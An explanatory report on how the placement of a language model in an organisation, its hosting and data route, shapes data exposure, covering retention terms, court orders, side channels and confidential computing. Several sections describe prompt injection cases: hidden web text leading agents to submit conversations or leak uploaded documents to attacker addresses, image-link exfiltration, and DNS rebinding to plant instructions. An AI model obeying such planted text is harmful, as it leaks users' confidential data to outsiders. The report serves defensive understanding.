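# Data exposure risks from where a language model sits in an organisation

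## What does it mean for a language model to sit next to an organisation's data?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, so it can discuss contracts or payroll in general. It has no information about a particular firm's contracts or payroll unless they were in the training text. Organisations mostly want help with their own material, so somebody has to give the model access to it. An employee might paste a customer's letter into a public chatbot, or a ministry might let a model search its whole document store.

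A language model works only from what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which the surrounding software supplies for each answer. The user's question is often a small part of that text. According to *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in December 2025, a production system also adds material such as the developer's standing instructions, the conversation history and data selected for that answer.

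### Location and route

The location is where the model runs. A public app is a chatbot that runs on the vendor's machines and that anyone can sign up for on standard terms. A provider's service also runs on an outside company's machines, but under a business contract. Employees use it in their office software, or the organisation's own programs call it over the internet. In a private cloud, the organisation rents machines from a cloud company, closes them off from the public internet and runs the model there itself. The organisation can also run the model on machines it owns.

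Everyday labels are looser than this. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, describes models that the UK's Department for Business and Trade calls self-hosted, though they run on Amazon's SageMaker service, inside a private network cut off from the public internet. This is a private cloud, because the department controls access but Amazon owns the hardware.

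The route is how data reaches the model. A person can type, paste or upload it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the context window before the model answers. The model can also use tools to request data from a mailbox or a customer database while it works. Data can also enter through training, most often fine-tuning, in which the organisation trains an existing model further on a relatively small set of its own examples.

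A connector is a link that lets a model read from or act on another system. Vendors use the word loosely. Microsoft's "Copilot connectors" copy outside content into a searchable index, which is retrieval, while other connectors query the outside system live. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out several steps, rather than only answering in text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stresses autonomy, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision. Agents tend to need broad access. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), which an outside expert wrote for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives examples such as browsing history, email, calendars, financial accounts and customer management platforms.

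Location and route taken together make up a placement. The grid below gives a familiar kind of product for each combination.

| Location | Typed in | Retrieved | Fetched through tools | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Chatbot on a public website that suggests marketing ideas | Chatbot that searches files saved in a user's account | Personal assistant with a link to the user's mailbox | Chatbot whose vendor trains later models on users' chats |
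| Provider's service | Chat assistant in office software | Office assistant that answers from company files | Support assistant that looks up live customer records | Provider's model, fine-tuned on a customer's data |
| Private cloud | Tool for analysing responses to a consultation | Staff handbook assistant on rented servers | Assistant that queries a sales database | Open model, fine-tuned on patient records |
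| Own machines | Small model on a developer's workstation | Search assistant for files on the internal network | Coding agent in a local code repository | Model that an organisation trains from scratch |

Either choice can change without the other. Microsoft runs two assistants on the same machines, but they can reach very different amounts of a company's data. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, employees using Copilot Chat have to supply company material themselves, by pasting it, uploading a file or having an internal web page open in the browser, unless they use an agent that already has access. Microsoft 365 Copilot finds material itself by searching the company's emails, chats and documents.

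A model can also run in different places with the same options for data access. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes a use case in which the model runs either on the organisation's premises or at a third party. In both versions, RAG can draw on local proprietary data, a mixture of local and web sources, or the web alone.

Amazon Web Services' *AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead ranks projects on a single scale, by how much the organisation owns. Its five scopes run from using a public app to training a model from scratch. This is a handy way to sort projects, but it puts all fine-tuning in one scope. The EDPB report cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service as one where customers fine-tune a model on their own data but can't access its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The same customer could also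 download an open model and fine-tune it in its own server room. Both projects fall in the same scope, but different people could get at the training data.

An organisation normally cannot run a model on its own machines if the developer keeps the weights private, so running a model in-house usually means choosing one with open weights or training one.

### One question, followed through a RAG assistant

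Suppose someone in a firm's purchasing department asks Microsoft 365 Copilot how much notice the firm must give to end a supplier's contract. Copilot is a convenient example because Microsoft publishes its data flow.

Much of the work in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) happens before anyone asks a question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces RAG to a Facebook research team in 2020 and describes the usual procedure. Software first cuts the documents into passages. Their size is a compromise, because long passages blur the main point and very short ones break up the sense. A separate model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a vector database stores the embeddings, usually with the passages they came from.

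When a question arrives, the software makes an embedding of that too and looks for the closest matches. One common measure is cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a passage embedding p, it is (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which means multiplying the two lists item by item, adding the results, and dividing by the product of their lengths as vectors. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Another model may re-sort the best candidates before the top few go forward. None of these calculations depends on who is asking, so any permission check has to happen separately.

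In Copilot's case Microsoft builds the index automatically, across the organisation's SharePoint files. Administrators can exclude particular sites but cannot turn the indexing off. So a service reads the supplier's contract before any employee asks about it, and the same service reads files that the buyer may not open. The index stays in the organisation's tenant, its own partition of Microsoft's cloud. The buyer's permissions come into play only with the question:

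1. The buyer signs in, under whatever rules the firm has set, such as a second proof of identity. From here on, Microsoft limits every read of the firm's data to what this employee may open. The documents are still in the tenant.

2. Copilot searches the index and Microsoft Graph, the interface to the firm's mail, chats and files. It reads under the buyer's identity and gets back only passages that the buyer could have opened by hand.

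3. Copilot joins those passages to the question and sends the whole text to the model. The Copilot service now holds a copy of the passages. The buyer's identity governed their selection, but the copied text carries no list of permitted readers.

4. The model produces an answer. Whoever runs its machines holds the question, the passages and the draft while this happens; here that is Microsoft. The model has no account of its own and checks nobody's rights. In the words of AWS, foundation models "have no concept of access control" over data they store or receive.

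5. Copilot processes the draft before anyone sees it. Microsoft lists further calls to Graph, again within the buyer's permissions, along with security, compliance and privacy checks.

6. The software writes a log. In Copilot Chat, which uses the same coordinating software, Microsoft stores both question and answer in Exchange, the firm's mail system, before the answer goes back to the user. Microsoft also gives administrators tools to search stored interactions and decide how long to keep them. An administrator can therefore read, under an administrator's identity, contract terms that the assistant found using the buyer's.

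7. The answer appears on the buyer's screen, with Microsoft supplying citations to check. The buyer now holds it too, and a copy stays in the chat history unless the buyer deletes it.

Other placements follow much the same sequence, but different parties hold the data. If the firm ran the model itself, the passages would go to its own servers instead of Microsoft's.

The identity used for the search can also change, which is easier to miss. SharePoint Europe's *Understanding Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an article on a trade site, contrasts two ways of supplying business data. Live connectors to systems such as Salesforce require the signed-in user to have access rights. A direct search of an Azure AI Search index doesn't apply that filter, so the results depend on how the index was built. An in-house assistant may likewise search under a service account, which belongs to software and has its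 own permissions. *AI Insights* warns that generative AI may reach any data open to the user or service account it runs under. If the assistant's service account can open every contract in the firm, the assistant will search all of them to answer the buyer's question.

### Why a model is not an ordinary database client

A payroll program also reads sensitive records on an employee's behalf, and firms have managed that risk for decades. The programmer writes the database query in advance and leaves marked slots for values such as a surname. The database engine treats whatever somebody types into a slot as a value and never as a command.

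A language model has no such slots. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the way models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. The developer's instructions, the buyer's question and the supplier's contract arrive as one run of tokens. Developers can label some of it as data and train the model to give instructions priority. This makes prompt injection, where the model follows a sentence in a document as if its user had written it, less likely, but it does not create a separate channel for commands. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever solve prompt injection as thoroughly as fixed queries solved the equivalent flaw in databases.

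A model's output is also harder to trace than a database's. A program can record which table and entry each database row came from, whereas a model writes new sentences in which every token can depend on anything in the context window and on the model's training. Nothing in the output itself records which source a sentence came from. Citations are useful to a person who checks them, but a citation to one document does not prove that the sentence drew on no other. If the window holds one passage open to all staff and another meant for the legal team, the model can merge them in a single sentence, and the software cannot reliably determine afterwards who may read it.

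This is why AWS advises organisations to restrict access before data enters the context window. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, goes further and recommends treating the model itself as a potential attacker. In one of its examples, a model that compares financial records can read several customers' files at once, which the ordinary interface prevents customers from doing. Anyone who can steer the model may get around that restriction. Applied literally, the recommendation would exclude many office assistants, since a useful one often reads both confidential files and mail from strangers. Still, asking how much harm the model could do with its access is a sound way to examine a design.

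### Permissions, trust boundaries and threat models

An access control list (ACL) identifies the people and groups allowed to open a document. NIST's glossary definition also includes the kind of access each one has, such as reading or changing. The list is attached to the document in its original store, so a passage copied elsewhere loses it unless someone builds software to copy the list too. Assistants also raise the question of how much of a document's content an answer may reveal. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "protected knowledge" as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy permits. For example, an assistant might be allowed to use salary records to calculate a department's average but not to reveal individual salaries.

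A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends marking these boundaries on diagrams of a system's components and the data flowing between them. In the buyer's case, one boundary runs between the firm and the company operating the model. Another runs between the firm's own documents and emails the supplier wrote. The second is harder to enforce because both kinds of text can end up in the same context window.

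A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, by what paths somebody could reach it, and what stops them. NIST's *threat modeling* entry classes the exercise as a form of risk assessment covering both attack and defence. The paths need not run through the chat box. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker can act on a RAG system without touching either the model or the user's visible question, for example by planting a document that the search will later find. Some paths need no attacker at all. A placement determines which of these exposures apply, and how much each one matters:

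- An outside provider holds the data, and its staff or systems may be able to see it.
- Somebody breaks into the machines that run the model.
- The system creates derived copies of the data, such as indexes, chat logs and caches.
- An assistant shows insiders files that the owners never meant them to see.
- Text from an outsider steers the model into giving data away.
- A model with tools changes records or misuses credentials.
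- A model trained on the data reproduces details of particular records, a result of memorisation.

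## Who else can see the data when an outside provider runs the model?

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks, but not while the model is processing it. A model can only work on readable text, so the provider's machines decrypt each prompt first, and somebody with enough control over those machines could read it. Some providers let customers hold the encryption keys for stored data, and OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists this among its business options. A customer who withdraws the key makes the stored data unreadable, but the provider still needs readable text to answer a prompt. For most customers, protection therefore depends on the provider's internal rules, its contract and how soon it deletes data.

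### Provider staff and abuse reviewers

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes fairly strict internal rules for business customers' data. By default, no employee can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged possible harm, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Eligible customers can also get logs showing when someone viewed their data.

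Flagging also affects how long the provider keeps the text. Anthropic normally deletes what customers send through its API, the interface that other programs call, within 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, if its classifiers flag a chat for breaching its usage policy, it may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A bank that asks a model to analyse a fraud scheme could plausibly trigger a classifier without breaking any rule, so Anthropic might keep some of the bank's most sensitive prompts the longest.

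Other providers have different rules on human review. In its consumer Gemini app, Google uses human reviewers to help protect its service and users, even when the user has switched off the "Keep Activity" setting. Microsoft lets eligible customers of its Azure cloud apply for abuse monitoring without human review, but warns that this may detect abuse less accurately.

### What the terms promise

Consumer and business terms differ most clearly on training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic makes a similar commitment in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Google and Microsoft have comparable terms for their office assistants. On consumer accounts, a setting controls whether chats are used for training, and changing it does not undo earlier training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that switching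 training off keeps a user's old and new chats out of future training, but does not remove data from finished models or training runs already under way.

Deletion also takes time. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. The table shows the ordinary terms, without these kinds of exceptions.

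| Service | Training use | How long the provider keeps chats | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | User's setting decides | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user deletes them, or a limit set by the firm (at least 90 days) | No |
| OpenAI: API | Not by default | 30 days in logs; some features store more | For qualifying customers |
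| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | User's setting decides | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | No |
| Anthropic: business chat and API | Only with permission | Saved chats until deletion, then up to 30 days; API data up to 30 days | By agreement, restricted for the strongest models |
| Google: consumer Gemini app | User's setting decides | 18 months by default | No |
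| Google: Gemini app in Workspace | Only with permission | Administrator decides; up to 72 hours with history off | No |
| Microsoft: consumer Copilot | User's setting decides | 18 months by default | No |
| Microsoft: Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not for foundation models | Firm's own retention rules | No |
| Microsoft: models on Azure | Only with permission | Depends on the feature; some store message history | Managed customers can apply to change abuse monitoring |

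Developers on Google's cloud platform can also get zero data retention if they turn off caching and obtain an exemption from abuse logging.

A provider that offers zero data retention may still keep some data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines the term as keeping no prompts or responses after a request is processed. OpenAI still retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes two of the company's products from zero retention: the web console, where developers try out prompts, and hosted agents, whose transcripts are kept until the customer deletes them. An engineer at a firm with a zero-retention agreement could therefore paste a real customer record into the console and leave a stored copy.

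In 2026, zero-retention agreements no longer covered some of the strongest models. On 9 June Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even from customers who had zero retention on older models. It argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, or use credentials stolen from a legitimate customer. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record would miss the pattern.

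That is a real security reason, but many regulated firms could not accept the policy. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives the type and severity of an alert, but no text. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on its own machines, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and send alerts to the customer's staff. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the Anthropic product's public beta on 24 November.

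Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for internal business applications, as described in *Covered Models*, but can withdraw the arrangement. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the dispute has increased some firms' interest in open models, which a company can run itself.

Under both new designs, the provider's employees no longer have access to the stored text. However, the customer has to protect a log of its own prompts, and the provider's software still reads the content. The customer has to trust that this software sends back only what the provider has described.

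### Staff who use a public app anyway

Even a good business contract does not protect text that an employee pastes into a personal account. In 2023 Samsung restricted generative AI on company devices after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT.

Few studies measure how often employees paste confidential data into chatbots, and most come from companies that sell monitoring software. They are still better than surveys, because they count what people pasted instead of what they remember or admit. Cyberhaven, one such company, examined the activity of 1.6 million workers at companies using its product. By June 2023, 4.7% had pasted confidential data into ChatGPT at least once, and confidential material made up 11% of what employees pasted. Harmonic Security, another vendor, analysed tens of thousands of prompts to several chatbots in late 2024 and classed 8.5% as containing sensitive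 data.

These percentages have different denominators, so they do not show a trend. Each company also decided what counted as sensitive, and firms that buy monitoring tools may not be typical. Academic evidence avoids the commercial interest but covers a different population. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined public chatbot conversations whose users had consented to collection, and found personally identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People may not think of a routine task like translation as disclosing anything, and this is probably true at work too.

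### Subcontractors

Providers use other companies for hosting, analytics and support, and each may hold some customer data. European data protection law requires a contract with any such processor and the customer's authorisation for further subcontractors. Anthropic reports that a business that adds a data vendor may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts.

How an organisation buys access to a model can change who holds its data. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, prompts sent to Claude through Amazon Bedrock stayed with AWS, while those sent through "Claude Platform on AWS" went into Anthropic's retention system. A procurement team could easily think the two names refer to the same product.

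A provider's supplier may hold less data than the provider does and still leak something useful to an attacker. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, a web analytics company that OpenAI used, including names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. The attacker did not get prompts or API keys, since Mixpanel had never held them, but a list of a provider's customers helps attackers write convincing phishing emails.

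### Courts

Even if a contract limits what a provider keeps, a court can order it to keep more. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles, and other publishers joined later. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

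OpenAI had not committed to preserving the output logs that it would otherwise delete. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered it to preserve and segregate all of them, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order doesn't give the number of chats, though Wang noted that the publishers' evidence suggested a significant volume.

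The order's effect depended on the type of account. According to OpenAI, it covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with API customers who lacked zero retention. OpenAI therefore held deleted chats even from small firms that had bought Team, a business plan. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, the version for universities. API customers with zero retention were also unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

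OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the retained data.

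A separate dispute concerned the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI has kept in the ordinary course of business. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 the district court upheld orders to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified logs. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* (2026) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected both that proposal and the privacy objection. De-identification removes names and similar details, so it gives less protection to a company whose unreleased product is recognisable from the text itself.

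### Intruders

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became widely known in January 2025 for a cheap and capable reasoning model. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, checked its public-facing systems and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, which included chat history in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. The database also accepted commands, so an intruder could have done more than read the data.

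Wiz told DeepSeek about the exposed database, DeepSeek promptly closed it, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January. Servers log many events besides conversations, so a million log entries does not mean a million conversations. Wiz limited its queries, so its account does not show how many users' chats were exposed or whether anyone else found them first.

The DeepSeek exposure came from an ordinary logging database that the company had left open, not from a flaw in the model. Encryption on disk does not protect data in a database that anyone can query. Audits and access controls make such mistakes less likely, and short retention limits the damage when they happen, since an intruder cannot take logs that the provider has already deleted.

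### Leaks that need no access to the text

Whoever carries the traffic between a user and a chatbot, such as an internet provider or the operator of a hotel's wireless network, can learn something about the conversation without breaking into the model provider or decrypting anything. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its approximate size or arrival time. The sequence of sizes and times tends to differ between subjects, so it can hint at what the conversation is about.

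*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that the lengths of individual tokens could be used to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55%. Providers responded by padding or grouping tokens. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, then showed that packet sizes and timings could still be used to infer the topic.

Researchers trained classifiers to separate questions about the legality of money laundering from a large set of unrelated questions, and tested them on traffic from 28 models. For many models, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of its alarms are correct with how many target conversations it catches. Real surveillance is harder because the topic of interest is rare, so the researchers also projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. At that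 ratio, the classifier could still catch 5 to 20% of the targets with no false alarms for many models.

An attacker has to choose a topic in advance and train on similar traffic, and learns only whether a conversation appears to be about that topic. That may still be enough to expose a company's secret merger talks. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral and xAI have also deployed fixes. Microsoft judged that its own change made the attack impractical. In the study's tests, random padding, grouping tokens and injecting dummy packets each weakened the attack but did not fully stop it. A customer can avoid the pattern of small pieces by requesting whole answers at once, but then has to wait for the full answer before seeing any of it.

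Caches shared between customers can also leak data. A model processes the entire prompt before it produces its first word, and providers often store the intermediate results so that a later prompt with the same beginning starts faster. If customers share that cache, one of them can submit a guess at another's prompt and measure the delay before the response begins. An unusually quick start suggests that somebody has recently sent the same opening text.

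Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for shared prompt caches by comparing response times statistically. They detected sharing across all users at seven providers, including OpenAI, but did not recover customers' private prompts. An attacker must closely guess how a prompt begins, so the method is better for confirming that someone is using a known template or document than for discovering an unknown one. The fix is to keep a separate cache for each organisation, and several providers changed their systems after the researchers contacted them. Separate caches cost more to run because the provider has to repeat work that a shared cache would have saved.

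### Running the model where the operator cannot look

Confidential computing tries to keep data from the company that owns the machine. It uses a processor that can run a program in a protected area, often a whole virtual machine, which the host's own operating system cannot read. AMD and Intel both sell server chips with this feature. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips extend it to the graphics processors that run most large models. A typical request goes as follows:

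1. The processor starts the protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

2. While loading the software, the processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.

3. The software creates an encryption key for incoming requests. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement and a fingerprint of that key. This is attestation.

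4. The client, meaning the user's device or the firm's own program, checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker and that the chip's internal software is up to date. It compares the measurement with that of a version it has decided to trust. It also checks that the report is recent, so that nobody can replay an old one.

5. If everything matches, the client encrypts the prompt with the key named in the report. Only software inside the protected area can open it.

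Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that logs every prompt would pass all of these checks if the client had approved its measurement, so somebody has to inspect the code before the client approves it.

*Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024) describes a service for AI requests too large for an iPhone or Mac, designed to limit who can see users' data. Apple publishes the software of every production release for researchers to examine. It also records a cryptographic measurement of each release in a public log, where past entries can't be changed without detection. A user's device sends data only to servers whose software appears in the log. Apple says the servers keep no data after answering and have no remote login that staff could use to look inside. An outside relay hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder to steer one person's request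 to a compromised machine. Apple relies mainly on the secure start-up and code-signing features of its own chips, while other systems rely on encrypted virtual machines.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for AI features on its phones. It combines Google's own AI chips with protected machines based on AMD processors, and the parts verify one another before passing data along. NCC Group reviewed the design and found a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' addresses, which could identify a user in some conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users adds noise. NCC Group concluded that the system strongly limits exposure unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. The system protects against a curious employee much better than a policy alone can, but the customer still has to trust Google.

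### Attacks on the protected hardware

In 2025 researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server could defeat several of these protections cheaply. For speed, the chips encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address becomes the same scrambled text every time, and they do not fully check whether somebody has put back an old copy. A small circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard can exploit these weaknesses.

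*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) describes a circuit board, built for about $50, that behaves normally while the server starts and then secretly redirects memory addresses. This let the researchers get around protections from both Intel and AMD on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) describes an attack on newer DDR5 servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The researchers used a device that only observed memory traffic, and recovered secret keys from patterns in the encrypted data, including keys that sign attestation reports on Intel machines.

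A stolen signing key does more harm than a single stolen prompt, because its holder can produce a report for a protected area that does not exist, and the report will pass the client's checks. Chuang and colleagues also used their keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential mode, so that a customer could receive seemingly valid assurances about a model that was running without protection.

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside the protection they claim for their products, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia pointed to physical security at data centres. These replies are consistent with the manufacturers' documentation but fit poorly with the way vendors market the technology, since the operator that a customer wants to exclude usually has physical access to the machines. A full repair would need memory encryption that varies with each write and detects old data, which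 would reduce speed, take up storage and probably require new chips.

Software attacks have also continued, and makers treat them differently. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center published *StackWarp*, an attack that lets someone who controls the host machine interfere with a program inside an AMD-protected virtual machine without using a circuit board. AMD accepted this as a flaw and issued updates, so a client that insists on current chip software can refuse unpatched machines.

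With confidential computing, an intruder who takes over the host's software or an administrator working remotely still has far more difficulty seeing the data than on an ordinary server. The remaining risk is physical access, so the operator's physical precautions matter. Apple, for example, photographs server components in high resolution before sealing each machine and fits a switch that detects tampering. A standard attestation report does not cover such precautions. It can show that a chip is genuine, but not whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench, so a customer also needs evidence of where the machine is and who can open it.

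## Does running the model in-house keep the data safe?

When an organisation runs a model on its own machines, no provider receives the prompts, so their safety no longer depends on a provider's staff, contract or hardware. However, the organisation still needs software to fetch documents and display answers, and that software can leak data wherever the model runs. The organisation also has to secure a server that a provider would otherwise look after.

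### What the organisation gains

PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration*, an August 2026 review by a firm that finds security flaws in AI products, describes the main benefits of a local model. No third party has to process what employees send to the model, so that data is no longer at risk from a provider's retention terms or a breach at the provider. A local model can also satisfy residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a particular country or region. This is simplest for a firm that operates in one region. A multinational with a single data centre may still send data across a border whenever someone at a foreign branch uses the model.

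Recent evidence suggests that avoiding an outside provider makes data considerably safer. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security firm Dragos sent out about two million prompts containing planted secrets, watched for anyone using the secrets, and found break-ins at three companies that host models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), none of the companies knew about the break-ins until the researchers told them, and some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-retention flag. In the largest breach, the attacker seems to have copied requests as they arrived, so a promise to delete them afterwards gave no protection.

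Many firms still use outside providers, partly because some developers keep their models' weights private. Hardware is another obstacle to running a model in-house. *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from the financial industry group FINOS, notes that the specialised processors needed to run a model are expensive and sometimes scarce, and that a data centre may need new power and cooling equipment that takes a long time to arrive.

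### Leaks after the model has answered

PromptArmor's main argument concerns the software that displays a model's answers or acts on them, which can often contact the outside world. For example, a chat window may automatically load any image that an answer refers to. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address containing company data, the window sends the data to the attacker when it requests the image, even if the model runs in-house. The remedy is to change the window, for instance by displaying answers as plain text or blocking requests to outside sites.

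PromptArmor classified 20 vulnerabilities it found in enterprise AI products from companies including Microsoft, Slack, Snowflake and Zoom. It traced none to where the model ran. Nine involved the screen that displayed answers or logs, and ten involved a weak or missing human approval step; one, in an IBM product, involved both. Of the other two, one came from poor limits on an agent's network access and the other from an unsafe way of starting a browser agent.

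One of the 20 affected Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own computer. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes a test in which a user asked Ollama's desktop app about a web page containing hidden instructions. The model followed them and requested a web address that included text from documents the user had uploaded earlier. Whoever controlled that address could read the text in their server's records, and the user did not have to approve anything. PromptArmor reported the problem in December 2025, followed up four times, and had received no reply when it published its findings in May 2026.

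The argument is convincing, but the figure of 20 adds little to it. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it benefits if customers believe that a local model is not enough. It also chose the 20 from what it says are hundreds of its own finds. Because it looks for flaws in applications, its list would be unlikely to include a theft inside a hosting company, like those Dragos detected. The review shows that moving the model in-house leaves a whole class of leaks in place, but it cannot show what share of all leaks belong to that class.

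*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published by the browser company Brave in June 2026, describes attacks on one cloud product and one that runs locally. Brave's researchers asked Mozilla's Tabstack, a cloud agent, to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page led the agent to copy the conversation into a form on the researchers' site and submit it. They also tested Cotypist, an autocomplete program that runs entirely on a Mac. Instructions in a local document made it suggest false text and could have made it suggest the user's credentials. Both developers confirmed the problems.

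The damage in Cotypist's case was smaller because the program can only suggest words, which the user has to press a key to accept. A local agent with access to email would not have this protection. Brave also points out that local models are usually less powerful, which may make them worse at telling planted instructions from genuine ones.

### What the organisation takes on

An organisation that runs its own model has to patch the servers, control who can use them and watch for abuse, which a provider's security staff would otherwise do. PromptArmor's list of new responsibilities includes dealing with malicious code in downloaded model files and attacks that overload the model or run up huge usage.

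Basic access control is easy to get wrong. Ollama's local interface does not require a login. This is reasonable on a fresh installation, which accepts connections only from the same computer, but changing one setting can open it to a whole network or the internet. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* how an engineer can expose the server by accident, even with a firewall switched on. Ollama's own example for Docker, a widely used tool for packaging software, makes the server reachable from other machines, and a common Linux firewall doesn't block the connection because Docker routes the traffic around it.

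A server closed to the internet may still be reachable through an employee's browser. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports a weakness in one way of connecting Nvidia's agent software to Ollama on Windows. A malicious page could use DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat an internal machine as part of the page's own site. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the local model.

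Software for running models locally may also offer cloud models. Cornelißen reports a November 2026 scan by the security firm Rapid7, in which 79% of open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. An employee who chose one of these models would send the prompt to an outside company, even if their employer had installed the program to prevent that. Administrators can switch the cloud models off.

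Updates also bring risks. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that Ollama's Windows version installed updates without checking that they came from its developer. An attacker who could control the response to an update request could run their own program on the machine. The security firm Striga had disclosed the problem in January, and it remained unpatched in May.

### How many model servers are open?

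SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 publicly reachable hosts running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts generated most of the activity.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use. SentinelLABS considers an open host with tools the most serious risk in its study, since a stranger could get the model to take actions as well as generate text. The percentage probably overstates how many hosts can do this, because Ollama lists tool use as a feature of a model whether or not anyone has connected a tool to it.

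In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr explains that researchers at the security firm Intruder instead searched public records of web certificates for names that suggested AI, such as addresses beginning with "ai" or "llm". They found about a million exposed services of all kinds. They then sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 1,652 of them, or about 31%, answered without requiring a login. Some replies suggested that the server handled medical questions or helped to manage a company's cloud systems.

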